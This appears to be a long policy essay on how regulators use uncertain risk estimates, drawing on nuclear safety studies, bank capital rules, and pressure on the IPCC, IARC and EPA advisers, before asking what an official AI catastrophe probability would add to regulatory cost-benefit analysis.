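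In 1977, after complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. The summary had said that its accident probabilities might be five times too high or too low. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that such error bounds were in general "greatly understated". The reviewers couldn't say by how much, or whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low.

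Lewis and colleagues found that the team had made the risk look larger by giving no credit for operators who improvise during an accident, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team had also dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, which made the risk look smaller. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the team claimed, and they found the calculations so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.

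The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the size of the problem. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study most likely overstated the risk, and that any understatement was by less than a factor of four. EPRI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. An EPRI report also disputed the review's main finding. According to *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in Nuclear Technology that compared the study with operating experience, the EPRI report concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly" so.

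In January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the Commission's endorsement of the study's executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). The Commission also said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable. It told its staff not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision, but let them use the probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took the criticisms into account. This distinction was sensible because an analyst who overstates every pipe-break frequency by the same factor will get the total risk wrong but may still correctly identify which of two emergency cooling systems is better.

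A few days later, the MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* gave the public a simpler message. It opened by saying that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been "unfounded". Lewis explained on the programme that the study had understated the uncertainty, but not necessarily the risk.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The reactor lost its normal supply of cooling water and shut down, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. The 1975 study had identified unplanned shutdowns, small coolant leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect these findings. The study had therefore correctly identified the types of failure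 involved in the accident, even though nobody could vouch for its estimate of the overall risk.

The accident provides much less evidence about the total itself. US commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 400 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2%, and at five times that rate it was about 10%. One early accident is a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, but it isn't enough to determine the correct rate.

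### Filtered vents after Fukushima

In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Operators struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure inside the containment. In March 2012, the NRC ordered reliable vents for 31 American boiling-water reactors with similar containments. Its staff then considered requiring vents that would still work after the core had melted, or adding filters to trap most of the radioactive material those vents would release.

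The staff presented the options to the five commissioners in November 2012, in paper SECY-12-0157. An enclosure, NRC's *Evaluation of Options*, shows how the staff calculated the benefits. For example, they expected a filtered vent to reduce the radiation dose to people within 50 miles by an average of 8.2 person-rem per reactor-year. (A person-rem is a unit of dose summed across a population.) They valued each person-rem at $2,000. Over the 25 years that a typical reactor had left to run, discounted at 3% a year, the reduction was worth about $290,000. They made similar calculations for workers' exposure and for damage to property on and off the site.

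The table gives the totals per reactor. The break-even frequencies in the last row follow from the staff's figures.

| | Unfiltered severe-accident vent | Filtered vent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.0 million | $16.1 million |
| Benefit if a core melts once in 50,000 reactor-years (best estimate) | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| Benefit if a core melts once in 5,000 reactor-years | $7.8 million | $13.4 million |
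| Accident frequency at which benefits equal costs | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 4,200 |

Neither vent passed at the best estimate. The filter failed even when the staff assumed that accidents were ten times as frequent.

The best estimate came from plant risk models and engineering judgment, but the historical accident rate was much higher. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major core-melt accidents, or about one per 4,800 reactor-years, which is close to the filter's break-even frequency. That rate may overstate the risk at American plants, because it includes Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor of a very different design, and because American plants were already adding equipment in response to Fukushima. An analyst could defend a frequency well above the staff's, but three accidents are too few to estimate how far above.

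The result also depended on how much damage an accident would do. In one of the staff's main accident simulations, off-site damage was $850 million. In a more pessimistic simulation, where the plant's water pools and sprays captured little of the radioactive material, it was $33 billion. Averting that loss would be worth $11.6 million per reactor at the original accident frequency. The staff were also considering doubling the value of a person-rem, which would bring the health benefit in the pessimistic case to $5.6 million. The two benefits total $17.2 million, slightly more than the filter's cost. The filter could therefore pass at the original accident probability, but only if the analyst made pessimistic assumptions about all of the accident's consequences.

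The staff recommended filters anyway. In the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, they estimated that filtered vents for all 31 reactors would cost $520 million to $670 million and bring quantified benefits of $42 million to $87 million. They then did a break-even analysis, writing the unquantified benefits as *B_Q* and calculating that filters would be worthwhile if *B_Q* was at least $630 million. *B_Q* included better emergency planning and "defence in depth", the principle that several independent barriers should stand between the fuel and the public. The staff assigned "a high value to each of the qualitative benefits" and concluded that filters were justified.

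That was a weak argument for such a large gap. To close it, the unquantified benefits had to be worth roughly 5 to 15 times as much as the quantified ones, by the staff's own figures. The staff ranked each option highest, middle or lowest on each factor. Such a ranking can show that filters protect people better than plain vents, but not that the difference is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff also listed uncertainty about accidents as a reason for filters, though they had already partly accounted for it by testing a higher accident frequency. If the true frequency was below the best estimate, the case for filters was even weaker.

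The NRC commissioners asked their staff for earlier cases in which qualitative factors had justified a change when the numbers indicated that it might not be worth its cost. In March 2013, the Commission approved the unfiltered vents and did not order filters (NRC 2013). According to the NRC's announcement, it also started work on a separate rule that would have required the same reactors to cool melted fuel and retain radioactive material. Power Magazine reported that many people saw the decision as a victory for the nuclear industry, and that some put the cost of filter equipment at $30 million or more per reactor. Mark Satorius, the NRC's executive director, later sent the commissioners a draft basis for the separate rule in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*. The commissioners ended that work in August 2015 without requiring filters.

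The Commission did approve vents, even though their quantified benefits also fell short of their costs. The shortfall was about $1.25 million per reactor, much smaller than the $14.8 million for filters.

The calculation was more useful for comparing the two vents than for judging either one. The benefits of both rise in proportion to the accident frequency, so the unfiltered vent brings between four and five times as much quantified benefit per dollar at any frequency. At the best estimate of one core melt in 50,000 reactor-years, adding the filter to an unfiltered vent would cost another $14.1 million and bring about $0.6 million in benefits. It would break even only if a core melted about once in 2,000 reactor-years. A commissioner who thought the best estimate was far too low could still conclude that the filter was much harder to justify than the vent.

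### Bank capital and the cost of a crisis

Bank regulators faced a similar choice after the 2008 financial crisis. A bank's capital is, roughly, money from its owners that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Regulators measure it as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more. More capital makes a banking crisis less likely, but it can make loans more expensive, which slows the economy.

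In *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital and liquidity requirements* (2010), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and regulators agree on international standards, estimated the net benefit of stronger requirements for banks. As with any other rule, it multiplied the reduction in the yearly probability of a crisis by the output lost in a crisis, then subtracted the output lost each year because loans cost more.

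Historically, countries had a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years, which is a probability of 4% to 5% a year. The Committee averaged the results of several models to estimate how capital would change this probability. With capital at 7% of risk-weighted assets, the yearly probability was 4.6%. It fell to 3.0% at 8%, 1.9% at 9% and 1.4% at 10%. Unlike the financial regulators in the *MetLife* case, the Committee estimated how likely distress was and how much the rule would reduce that likelihood. Each extra percentage point of capital raised the interest rate on loans by about 0.13 percentage points and lowered output by about 0.09%.

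The loss was much harder to settle. The Committee reviewed published estimates of the output lost in past crises, added up over future years and discounted to the date of the crisis. Where output eventually returned to its old path, the typical loss was 19% of one year's output. The median of all the comparable studies was 63%, which implies a moderate permanent loss. Studies that found a large permanent effect put it at 158%. Raising capital from 7% to 8% cuts the probability of a crisis by 1.6 percentage points, so the three losses give these results:

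| Effect of a crisis on output | Loss, share of a year's output | Yearly benefit of 8% capital | Yearly cost | Net yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 19% | 0.30% | 0.09% | 0.21% |
| Moderate permanent | 63% | 1.01% | 0.09% | 0.92% |
| Large permanent | 158% | 2.53% | 0.09% | 2.44% |

A permanent loss of output is much larger than a temporary one because it recurs every year. At the Committee's discount rate of 5%, losing 3% of output for five years costs about 13% of a year's output, while losing 3% permanently costs 60%. Economists can't observe which has happened, because that depends on how the economy would have grown without the crisis. If they assume that the growth of an unsustainable boom would have continued, they will find a permanent loss even where output has returned to a normal path.

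The first extra percentage point of capital is worthwhile under all three assumptions, so regulators needed to resolve the dispute only to decide how much more capital to demand, not whether to demand more. On the Committee's rounded figures, further increases stop being worthwhile at a capital ratio of about 10% if losses are temporary and about 13% if they are moderately permanent. If they are large and permanent, increases are still worthwhile at 15%, the highest ratio for which the Committee estimated a crisis probability. A single "optimal" ratio would therefore have been falsely precise, even though the historical frequency of crises was fairly well established.

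The Committee didn't adopt one. In September 2010 it announced a standard of 7%, including a buffer that banks can draw on in bad times. It also defined capital more strictly than before, so its 7% was a tougher requirement than 7% in the study.

Later researchers mostly confirmed that more capital was worthwhile but disagreed about how much. In *Optimal Bank Capital* (2013), Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano put the best ratio at about 20%. A Bank of England team led by Brooke (2015) estimated only 10% to 14%, partly because it expected new procedures for closing failed banks to make crises rarer and less costly. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017), at the US Federal Reserve, estimated 13% to 26%, a wide range they attributed partly to uncertainty about the cost of a crisis. The studies define capital in slightly different ways, but this can't explain most of the spread. The Basel Committee reviewed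 the research in 2019 and concluded that the best level was probably similar to or higher than its original estimates.

These economists could draw on dozens of banking crises in many countries, yet their recommended ratios differed by more than a factor of two. Better estimates of how often crises happen would have done little to narrow that gap, because the economists disagreed mainly about how much each crisis costs.

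## Pressure on scientific panels whose numbers carry regulatory consequences

The economists who disagreed about bank capital were helping to decide how much capital banks would have to hold. When a scientific estimate has such consequences, the people who will gain or lose from it have a reason to influence it. They can choose who sits on the panel, negotiate the wording of its conclusions, or attack its credibility and funding. Scientists who expect this may censor themselves. In some well-documented cases from climate and health regulation, panels seldom changed a number under pressure, but governments had more success in changing a report's summary or replacing the people who gave the advice.

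### The price of a life in 1995

For its second assessment of climate change, the IPCC had a team of economists estimate the damage from warming. They counted deaths at the value of a statistical life, which is higher in rich countries because people there can pay more to reduce a risk. The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that the values ran from $1.5 million in the richest countries down to $100,000 in poorer ones. David Pearce, an economist at University College London who co-wrote the chapter containing the estimates, defended the values.

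India's environment minister wrote to ministers around the world, calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". In July 1995, at an IPCC meeting in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed the summary of the chapter. They wanted every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. Campaigners also feared that the low values would make inaction look cheaper than prevention. According to the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, the chapter implied that doubling carbon dioxide would cost 1.5% to 2% of world output, while preventing it would cost more than 2%.

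David Pearce replied that there was no scientific basis for valuing all lives at the rich-country level, and that averaging the values would hardly change the conclusions. Suppose that warming kills 10 people in rich countries and 90 in poor ones:

| Value per life | Total damage | Share from deaths in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $24 million | 37.5% |
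| The average, $240,000, for everyone | $24 million | 90% |
| $1.5 million for everyone | $150 million | 90% |

As he said, using an average leaves the total unchanged, but the objectors' preferred value makes it about six times as large. Evidence about the climate cannot settle which value to use, because the choice depends on how much a country should count the harm it does to people elsewhere. Michael Grubb, another IPCC author, later wrote that many of his colleagues thought the governments were basically right.

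IPCC rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, so the two sides deadlocked. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, as governments finally approved it, still gives damage estimates that tend to be a few percent of world output, but with many qualifications. Governments and authors agreed to state that there was no consensus on how to value lives, that using rich-country values would raise the estimated damage several-fold, and that the IPCC endorsed no particular range for the damage from a tonne of carbon. David Pearce formally dissented.

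The chapter seems to have changed much less than the summary. Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?* (2007) claims that the economists had to redo their analysis, but Costanza (1997), reviewing the published volume, complained that it still valued lives by income. He also expected readers to remember only the headline figure, damage of 1% to 2% of national output in developed countries. An official who read only the chapter would therefore have been more confident in the estimate than one who read only the summary.

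The objectors later got more of what they wanted. Three of the economists, Fankhauser, Tol and Pearce, reported in *Extensions and alternatives to climate change impact valuation* (1998) that damage estimates were "quite sensitive" to choices of this kind. In *The Use of Average Damages*, a section of its 2001 assessment, the IPCC presented a single value of about $1 million for everyone as a way to reflect the equal value of lives. By 2007 it was describing this approach as its recommendation.

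### Line-by-line approval

Governments negotiate every IPCC summary, usually with less bitterness. The summaries need "approval", one of three levels of endorsement (IPCC, 2024). Delegates and scientists go through the draft together and have to agree on each sentence. Governments accept the long chapters without negotiating their text. Because the summary has to be consistent with the chapters, delegates can delete or qualify a finding more easily than they can insert a number of their own.

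Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared drafts with approved texts. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, the final summaries were 17% to 53% longer than the drafts. Passages on the observed rise in temperature grew by 67%, and text on the "hiatus", a period of slower warming after 1998, grew by 137%. Mach and colleagues followed only one summary through every stage, and most of its revisions came before the session with governments.

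This suggests that governments don't generally strip out the science. But a longer passage can still make a weaker claim, and three of the study's four authors had helped run the IPCC's working group on climate impacts. Carnegie Science, which announced the study, said the text may get shorter on the most sensitive subjects. In April 2014, delegates approving the summary on cutting emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions were growing. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the work on international cooperation, complained that they also cut almost three-quarters of the text on that subject. The deleted material remained in the chapters. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* recounts that Finland wanted the latest synthesis report to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia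 objected and the line stayed out.

These deletions affected what ministers were likely to read, but they didn't replace one estimate with another. Estimates of economic damage were contentious again in 2014. Climate Home News' *IPCC* compares an October 2013 draft with the final summary, which adds a warning that such estimates are difficult and that losses are "more likely than not to be greater" than the stated range. Richard Tol, who co-led the work on that topic, had left the writing team because he found the report too alarmist. The comparison doesn't show whether the delegates or the remaining authors added the warning.

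Governments' involvement also gives the IPCC some of its authority. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) calls their endorsement a key element of the organisation's perceived success. But the practical effect of endorsement has limits. The United States joined in approving the IPCC's 2021 findings but later, under another president, repealed its own finding that greenhouse gases endanger health.

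### Glyphosate

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether substances can cause cancer. In March 2015 it classified glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". "Probably" refers to the strength of the evidence, not to anyone's chance of getting cancer. The Food Packaging Forum points out that IARC identifies hazards without assessing the risk, which depends on how much of a substance people take in. But California lists IARC's carcinogens under a law that requires warnings to consumers, and thousands of people with cancer cited the classification in lawsuits against Monsanto.

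Much of the response targeted IARC. In a briefing for its governing bodies, IARC (2018) traced many of the criticisms in the media to one Reuters journalist, and others to an article that Forbes removed from its website after the New York Times revealed that Monsanto had ghostwritten it. The US House science committee threatened to cut IARC's funding, as Domel reports for the Texas Farm Bureau, and held a hearing on the agency in February 2018. IARC wrote to Congress that its scientists had been pressed to answer allegations about their private deliberations, and that it had reminded all parties not to intimidate them.

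IARC was defending itself, and some of the criticism was legitimate. EPA and the European Food Safety Authority had reviewed partly different evidence and judged glyphosate unlikely to cause cancer, so critics could reasonably ask how IARC's panel had reached a different conclusion. IARC refused to publish its drafts, but scientists at the meeting could read them. One of them, an observer from Monsanto, told the media that the panel had followed IARC's procedures.

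IARC kept its classification of glyphosate. Monsanto and farm groups had more success challenging the classification's legal effect, and in 2023 a federal appeals court barred California from requiring a cancer warning for glyphosate. Regulators can therefore lose a rule that depends on a panel's finding even when the panel stands by it.

### Replacing the advisers

An administration that dislikes the scientific advice it gets can look for other scientists. By law, the EPA consults a seven-member Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee on its air pollution limits. In 2015, the agency added a panel of 20 specialists to help the committee review the limit on fine particles. In 2017, the EPA administrator barred scientists from serving on the agency's advisory committees while they held EPA research grants. Former advisers objected that this excluded highly qualified people, according to the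 Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Courts rejected the ban in 2020.

In October 2018, EPA's acting administrator, Andrew Wheeler, dissolved the specialist panel. Christopher Frey, a panel member, told NC State that the members learned of it from a press release and that Wheeler later said he wanted to speed up the review. Fifteen of the dismissed experts protested in a letter (CASAC PM Review Panel, 2018). Reilly (2018) reports in *Air Pollution* that two scientists Wheeler had just appointed to the committee also wanted the panel back. The dismissed experts met anyway in 2019, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

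| Advisers | Advice on the annual limit, micrograms per cubic metre | EPA's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Committee without the panel, 2019 | Most members: keep 12 | Kept 12 in 2020 |
| Dismissed panel, 2019 | 8 to 10 | None |
| New committee with a new panel, 2022 | Most members: 8 to 10 | Lowered the limit to 9 in 2024 |

The recommended number changed when the advisers changed. The second and third rows aren't independent evidence of this, though, because some of the dismissed experts were also among the new advisers. The Biden administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021 before appointing a new one, and the Trump administration dismissed that committee's members in January 2025. EPA makes the final decision and might have chosen the same limits with other advisers. But it has to explain any important departure from the committee's advice, so a sympathetic committee makes its choice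 easier to defend.

In 2025 the Energy Department created a panel of five researchers who doubted mainstream conclusions about climate change, and the panel sent a report to EPA in May. EPA used the report when it proposed to repeal its finding on greenhouse gases, according to The Wildlife Society's *Judge order creates obstacle for Trump's climate agenda*. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, alleging that the government had concealed the panel for months and picked only sceptics, in breach of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law on the openness and balance of such committees.

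In September 2025 Judge William Young ruled that the act applied to the group but denied an injunction because he found no irreparable injury. On 30 January 2026 he declared that the group had not been exempt from the act. Bloomberg Government's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026) reports that he found the Energy Department had acted unlawfully. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he was satisfied that the government had repaired the harm by disclosing the records, and he dismissed EPA from the case for lack of persuasive evidence against it.

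EPA completed the repeal the following month. The report may have had little influence on that decision, because President Trump had told EPA on his first day in office to reconsider the finding, before the group wrote anything. EPA's proposal also relied on legal arguments about its powers. But the report, which five people wrote in a few months, gave the agency a document to cite against the IPCC.

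### Whether scientists understate danger

Self-censorship is hard to document because sentences that an author decides not to write leave no record. Global Dashboard's blogger thinks IPCC authors later left out the cost of climate damage because they remembered the row of 1995, and claims nobody has since dared to touch the value of life. The IPCC's next report, in 2001, did discuss the value of life, which contradicts the second claim at least for that report.

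Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue more broadly, in *Climate change prediction*, that scientists have tended to underestimate the effects of warming, "erring on the side of least drama", even though climate sceptics often accuse them of alarmism. Satellites, for example, measured a sea level rise of about 3.2 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011, compared with about 2 in the IPCC's central projection. In 2007 the IPCC projected a further rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets because it could not estimate one. A planner who took 59 centimetres as the worst case would have assumed no further acceleration.

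Panels and officials have also erred in the other direction. In the same 2007 assessment, the IPCC wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In 2013, it reported that 111 of 114 climate simulations had warmed faster than observed temperatures did from 1998 to 2012. In its 2007 discussion of the cost of cutting emissions, the IPCC cited six studies, all of which found that environmental tax reform creates jobs. It overlooked a survey of 94 estimates in which the average gain in employment was 0.64%, with a standard deviation of 1.33%. US officials also used a distribution for climate sensitivity that later proved to assign too much probability to very high values.

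*Climate change prediction* acknowledges cases of over-prediction but describes them as less frequent than under-prediction. That may be true of the physical science, but Brysse and colleagues discuss selected examples. A fairer test would check every projection made before a certain date. Brysse and colleagues also trace the bias toward under-prediction partly to scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism, which would make scientists cautious even without pressure.

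The long passages on the hiatus may be a sign of outside pressure. Lewandowsky and Oreskes (2016) note that contrarians had claimed for nearly a decade that global warming had stopped, although many indicators showed that it continued. Scientists may have given the slowdown more space because of these claims, but they also had a good scientific reason to discuss it, since their models had not reproduced it.

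Caution may mean something different in other fields. An engineer being careful about a reactor usually assumes that an accident will be worse than expected, whereas a climate scientist trying to avoid drama leans towards a lower figure. Companies could accuse an AI panel of hype, and the companies' critics could accuse it of complacency, so the climate evidence doesn't show whether the panel would lean towards a higher or lower estimate.

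### Safeguards

Many scientific bodies try to protect themselves by leaving policy to others. IPCC authors are not allowed to recommend policies, and IARC does not advise governments on how to regulate. This may have helped their findings survive. The economists' 1995 chapter and the glyphosate classification both stood, although governments changed the summary and a court blocked the warning label. But staying out of policy did not prevent the attacks, because opponents cared about the consequences of the findings. IARC had little control over those consequences once California linked a legal duty to its list.

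Panels can also publish each member's judgment. IPCC procedures have long asked lead authors to "clearly identify disparate views" that have significant support. This usually means describing the views in words, but individual numbers would reveal more. If eight experts put a probability at 1% and two put it at 20%, the average is 4.8%, and an official who removed those two would cut it to 1%. If the panel had published all ten answers, anyone could see how much the average depended on those two. In 1995 Granger Morgan and David Keith published the individual judgments of 16 climate scientists, identified only by number. Publishing individual judgments shows disagreement, but there is little evidence that it reduces pressure. IARC's experience suggests that publishing names could increase pressure, and colleagues in a small field may recognise one another even without names.

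A fixed protocol sets the questions, the choice of experts and the method of combining their answers before anyone knows the result. In the 1980s, two large studies gave very different estimates of earthquake risk at the same American reactors. A committee led by Robert Budnitz concluded in 1997 that many of the differences came from how the studies had used their experts. It designed such a protocol, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now uses. The committee's finding is evidence that procedure affects estimates, but nobody has tested whether a protocol protects estimates from political interference.

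Medicine offers indirect evidence. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 trials did. Other changes in medicine may have contributed, but we would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been free to choose which outcome to emphasise. If a panel fixed its questions and method in public, later changes would similarly be easier to notice, though whoever chose the experts could still influence the results.

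Independent review has a mixed record. The Lewis review led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to withdraw its endorsement of the Reactor Safety Study's summary. After the IPCC's error about Himalayan glaciers, the IPCC and the United Nations asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures, and the IPCC then adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Both bodies had wanted the advice or had to answer to someone who did. In September 2025 the National Academies concluded that the evidence for EPA's 2009 finding on greenhouse gases had become stronger, but EPA repealed the finding anyway. Reviews can still be useful years later. EPA used the Academies' 2017 advice on the social cost of carbon when it revised its estimates in 2023.

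## What an official panel's AI catastrophe figure would add to a regulatory analysis

Two international scientific bodies already assess AI for governments, and either could publish a probability of catastrophe. Neither put one in the executive summary of its latest report. If either published one, an agency would know the most a rule could be worth, but would still have to work out how much of the risk the rule removes.

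### What the two bodies say about likelihood

Governments started the older series of assessments after a summit at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, write that those governments wanted institutions to be able to act on AI risks "in proportion to their severity and likelihood". The summary describes likelihood in words, although that aim seems to call for probabilities. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas. They also caution that experts' views on the likelihood of such scenarios vary widely, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.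 The chapter on risks opens with a warning that including a risk doesn't imply that it is likely.

For AI progress up to 2030, they use four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, in which progress stalls, slows down, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive work. They call all four plausible but don't assign probabilities. If an agency's rule were worthwhile only in the fourth scenario, the agency would have to estimate that scenario's probability itself.

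The United Nations General Assembly created the second body in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the older series and co-chairs the UN panel, said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, as reported in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. This is a very weak claim about probability, since people who put the risk at anywhere from one in a million to 50% could agree with it.

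Neither body explains in its summary why it gives no probability of catastrophe, but both describe gaps in the evidence that would make one hard to produce. The UN panel reports that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological weapons, but says the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues note that the evidence on some future risks comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists predicting risks and assessing loss-of-control risk among the problems for researchers to work on.

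Both bodies' mandates would allow them to publish a probability of catastrophe. The UN panel has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and publishing a probability doesn't prescribe a policy. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, with governments free to use its reports when they make policy. Bengio and colleagues also make no specific policy recommendations, but they had full discretion over what to include. Both bodies already publish forecasts that rest on expert judgment. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a survey whose median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

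Agreement is a bigger obstacle. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Contributors to the first edition of the older series, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major". Contributors to the 2026 edition included Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that no existing probability of AI extinction is good enough for policy. A panel that waited for such people to agree on a figure might never publish one. But the UN panel's mandate also covers documenting disagreements, so it could publish the spread of its members' answers instead.

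The General Assembly barred the UN panel from assessing military uses of AI, so the panel's probability of catastrophe would leave out disasters caused by AI weapons. An agency analysing export controls on advanced chips would need to add the risk of those disasters.

### A ceiling on the benefit

The rule in the earlier break-even example costs $10 billion a year and has to cut the annual probability of an event that kills a million Americans by 0.1 percentage points to break even. If a panel put that probability at 0.05%, removing the risk completely would be worth $5 billion a year, so the rule could not break even. At 5%, the rule would only have to remove a fiftieth of the risk.

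A rule's benefit also depends on the share of the risk it removes, which the panel's figure doesn't measure. For example, an official might think the rule would remove somewhere between 1% and 20% of the risk.

| Panel's figure for the annual probability | Reduction the rule would achieve, percentage points | Decision (the rule needs 0.1 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0005 to 0.01 | Reject |
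| 0.4% | 0.004 to 0.08 | Reject |
| 2% | 0.02 to 0.4 | Unclear |
| 5% | 0.05 to 1 | Unclear |
| 12% | 0.12 to 2.4 | Adopt |

If the panel's figure is below 0.5%, she can reject the rule, and if it is above 10%, she can approve it. Between those thresholds, she still has to know how well the rule works. The upper threshold is 20 times the lower one because her highest estimate of the rule's effectiveness is 20 times her lowest, so a more precise figure from the panel wouldn't narrow the range. None of the large expert surveys implies an annual probability above 10% for an event of this size. A panel's figure could therefore be enough for her to reject a rule this expensive, but hardly ever enough to approve one.

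If the rule cost only $100 million a year, the unclear zone would run from 0.005% to 0.1%, and a figure of 2% would be enough to justify it. That conclusion would still depend on her belief that the rule removes at least 1% of the risk.

The ceiling also holds only if the panel's figure is a probability-weighted average of all the values its members think possible. Suppose they see a 90% chance that the true annual probability is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 2%. At their most likely value, 0.05%, the $10 billion rule could not pay for itself even if it removed all the risk. Their average is about 0.25%, at which the rule would pay for itself if it removed about two-fifths of the risk. If the panel published a "most likely" value, as the IPCC did for climate sensitivity, the agency would have to guess the average.

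The agency would also need to check what period the panel's figure covers and whose deaths it counts. If the 5% covered a decade instead of a year, the annual probability would be about 0.5%, and the rule would have to remove a fifth of the risk instead of a fiftieth. An international panel would probably count deaths worldwide. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, only about 41,000 would be American. A US agency that counted only those deaths would value the loss at about $410 billion, and the rule would have to cut the probability by 2.4 percentage points instead of 0.1.

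With the event, the period and the place defined, even an inaccurate common figure would help reviewers compare agencies' analyses if every agency had to start from it or explain why it didn't. Today, an agency analysing an AI rule can choose whichever expert survey suits the rule, much as agencies once chose their own values for a ton of carbon dioxide.

The figure would not add much evidence, though. A panel's members would have to rely on the same incidents, tests and surveys as everyone else, and nobody has shown that they forecast better than other experts. If both bodies published 2%, an agency shouldn't treat the figures as independent estimates, because the bodies share a chair and the UN panel repeatedly cites the work of Bengio and colleagues.

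### Ways to misuse the figure

Opponents of regulation could use a low figure to argue that AI is safe. If a panel put the annual probability of the million-death event at 0.05%, opponents could say that scientists were 99.95% sure nothing would happen that year. People often treat a small probability as zero instead of multiplying it by the loss. In this case, multiplying gives 500 expected deaths a year, enough to justify a cheap rule that removed even a small part of the risk. The panel's estimate may also be low partly because its members expect present safeguards to continue, so it would be a poor reason to repeal them.

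The panel could reduce this danger by publishing the expected number of deaths beside the probability and listing the safeguards it assumed. The danger would remain if the panel published no figure, because an agency without one may treat the risk as zero, as some agencies did with carbon dioxide.

A high figure could seem to justify almost any rule. At 5% a year, the expected loss from the million-death event is $500 billion, and an agency could compare that with a rule's $10 billion cost as if the rule would eliminate the risk. Several agencies could also claim the same reduction. If two rules would each halve a 5% risk, together they would reduce it to 1.25%, a drop of 3.75 percentage points. But if two agencies each started from 5%, each would claim 2.5 points, for a total of 5, as if the two rules would eliminate the risk.

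OIRA could prevent both errors by returning any analysis that gives neither an estimate of effectiveness nor a break-even share, and by lowering the common baseline whenever a rule takes effect. But a panel has no power over how OIRA's reviewers use its figure.

If the panel published a range, someone would probably reduce it to its midpoint, because a single number is easier to use in a spreadsheet. The midpoint of 0.01% and 5% is about 2.5%, roughly three times the average from weighting each order of magnitude equally. If half the panel's members believed 0.01% and half believed 5%, the midpoint would be a fair average of their views, but it would hide that half of them thought the rule's benefits couldn't exceed its costs.

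As Bayesians could reply, the agency has to weight the values somehow, and averaging them is better than choosing whichever end it likes. But the panel is better placed to choose the weights than an agency economist. It could publish its members' individual answers or its own average, which would avoid the guesswork that followed the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity. The agency should then show its result at both ends of the range as well as at the average.

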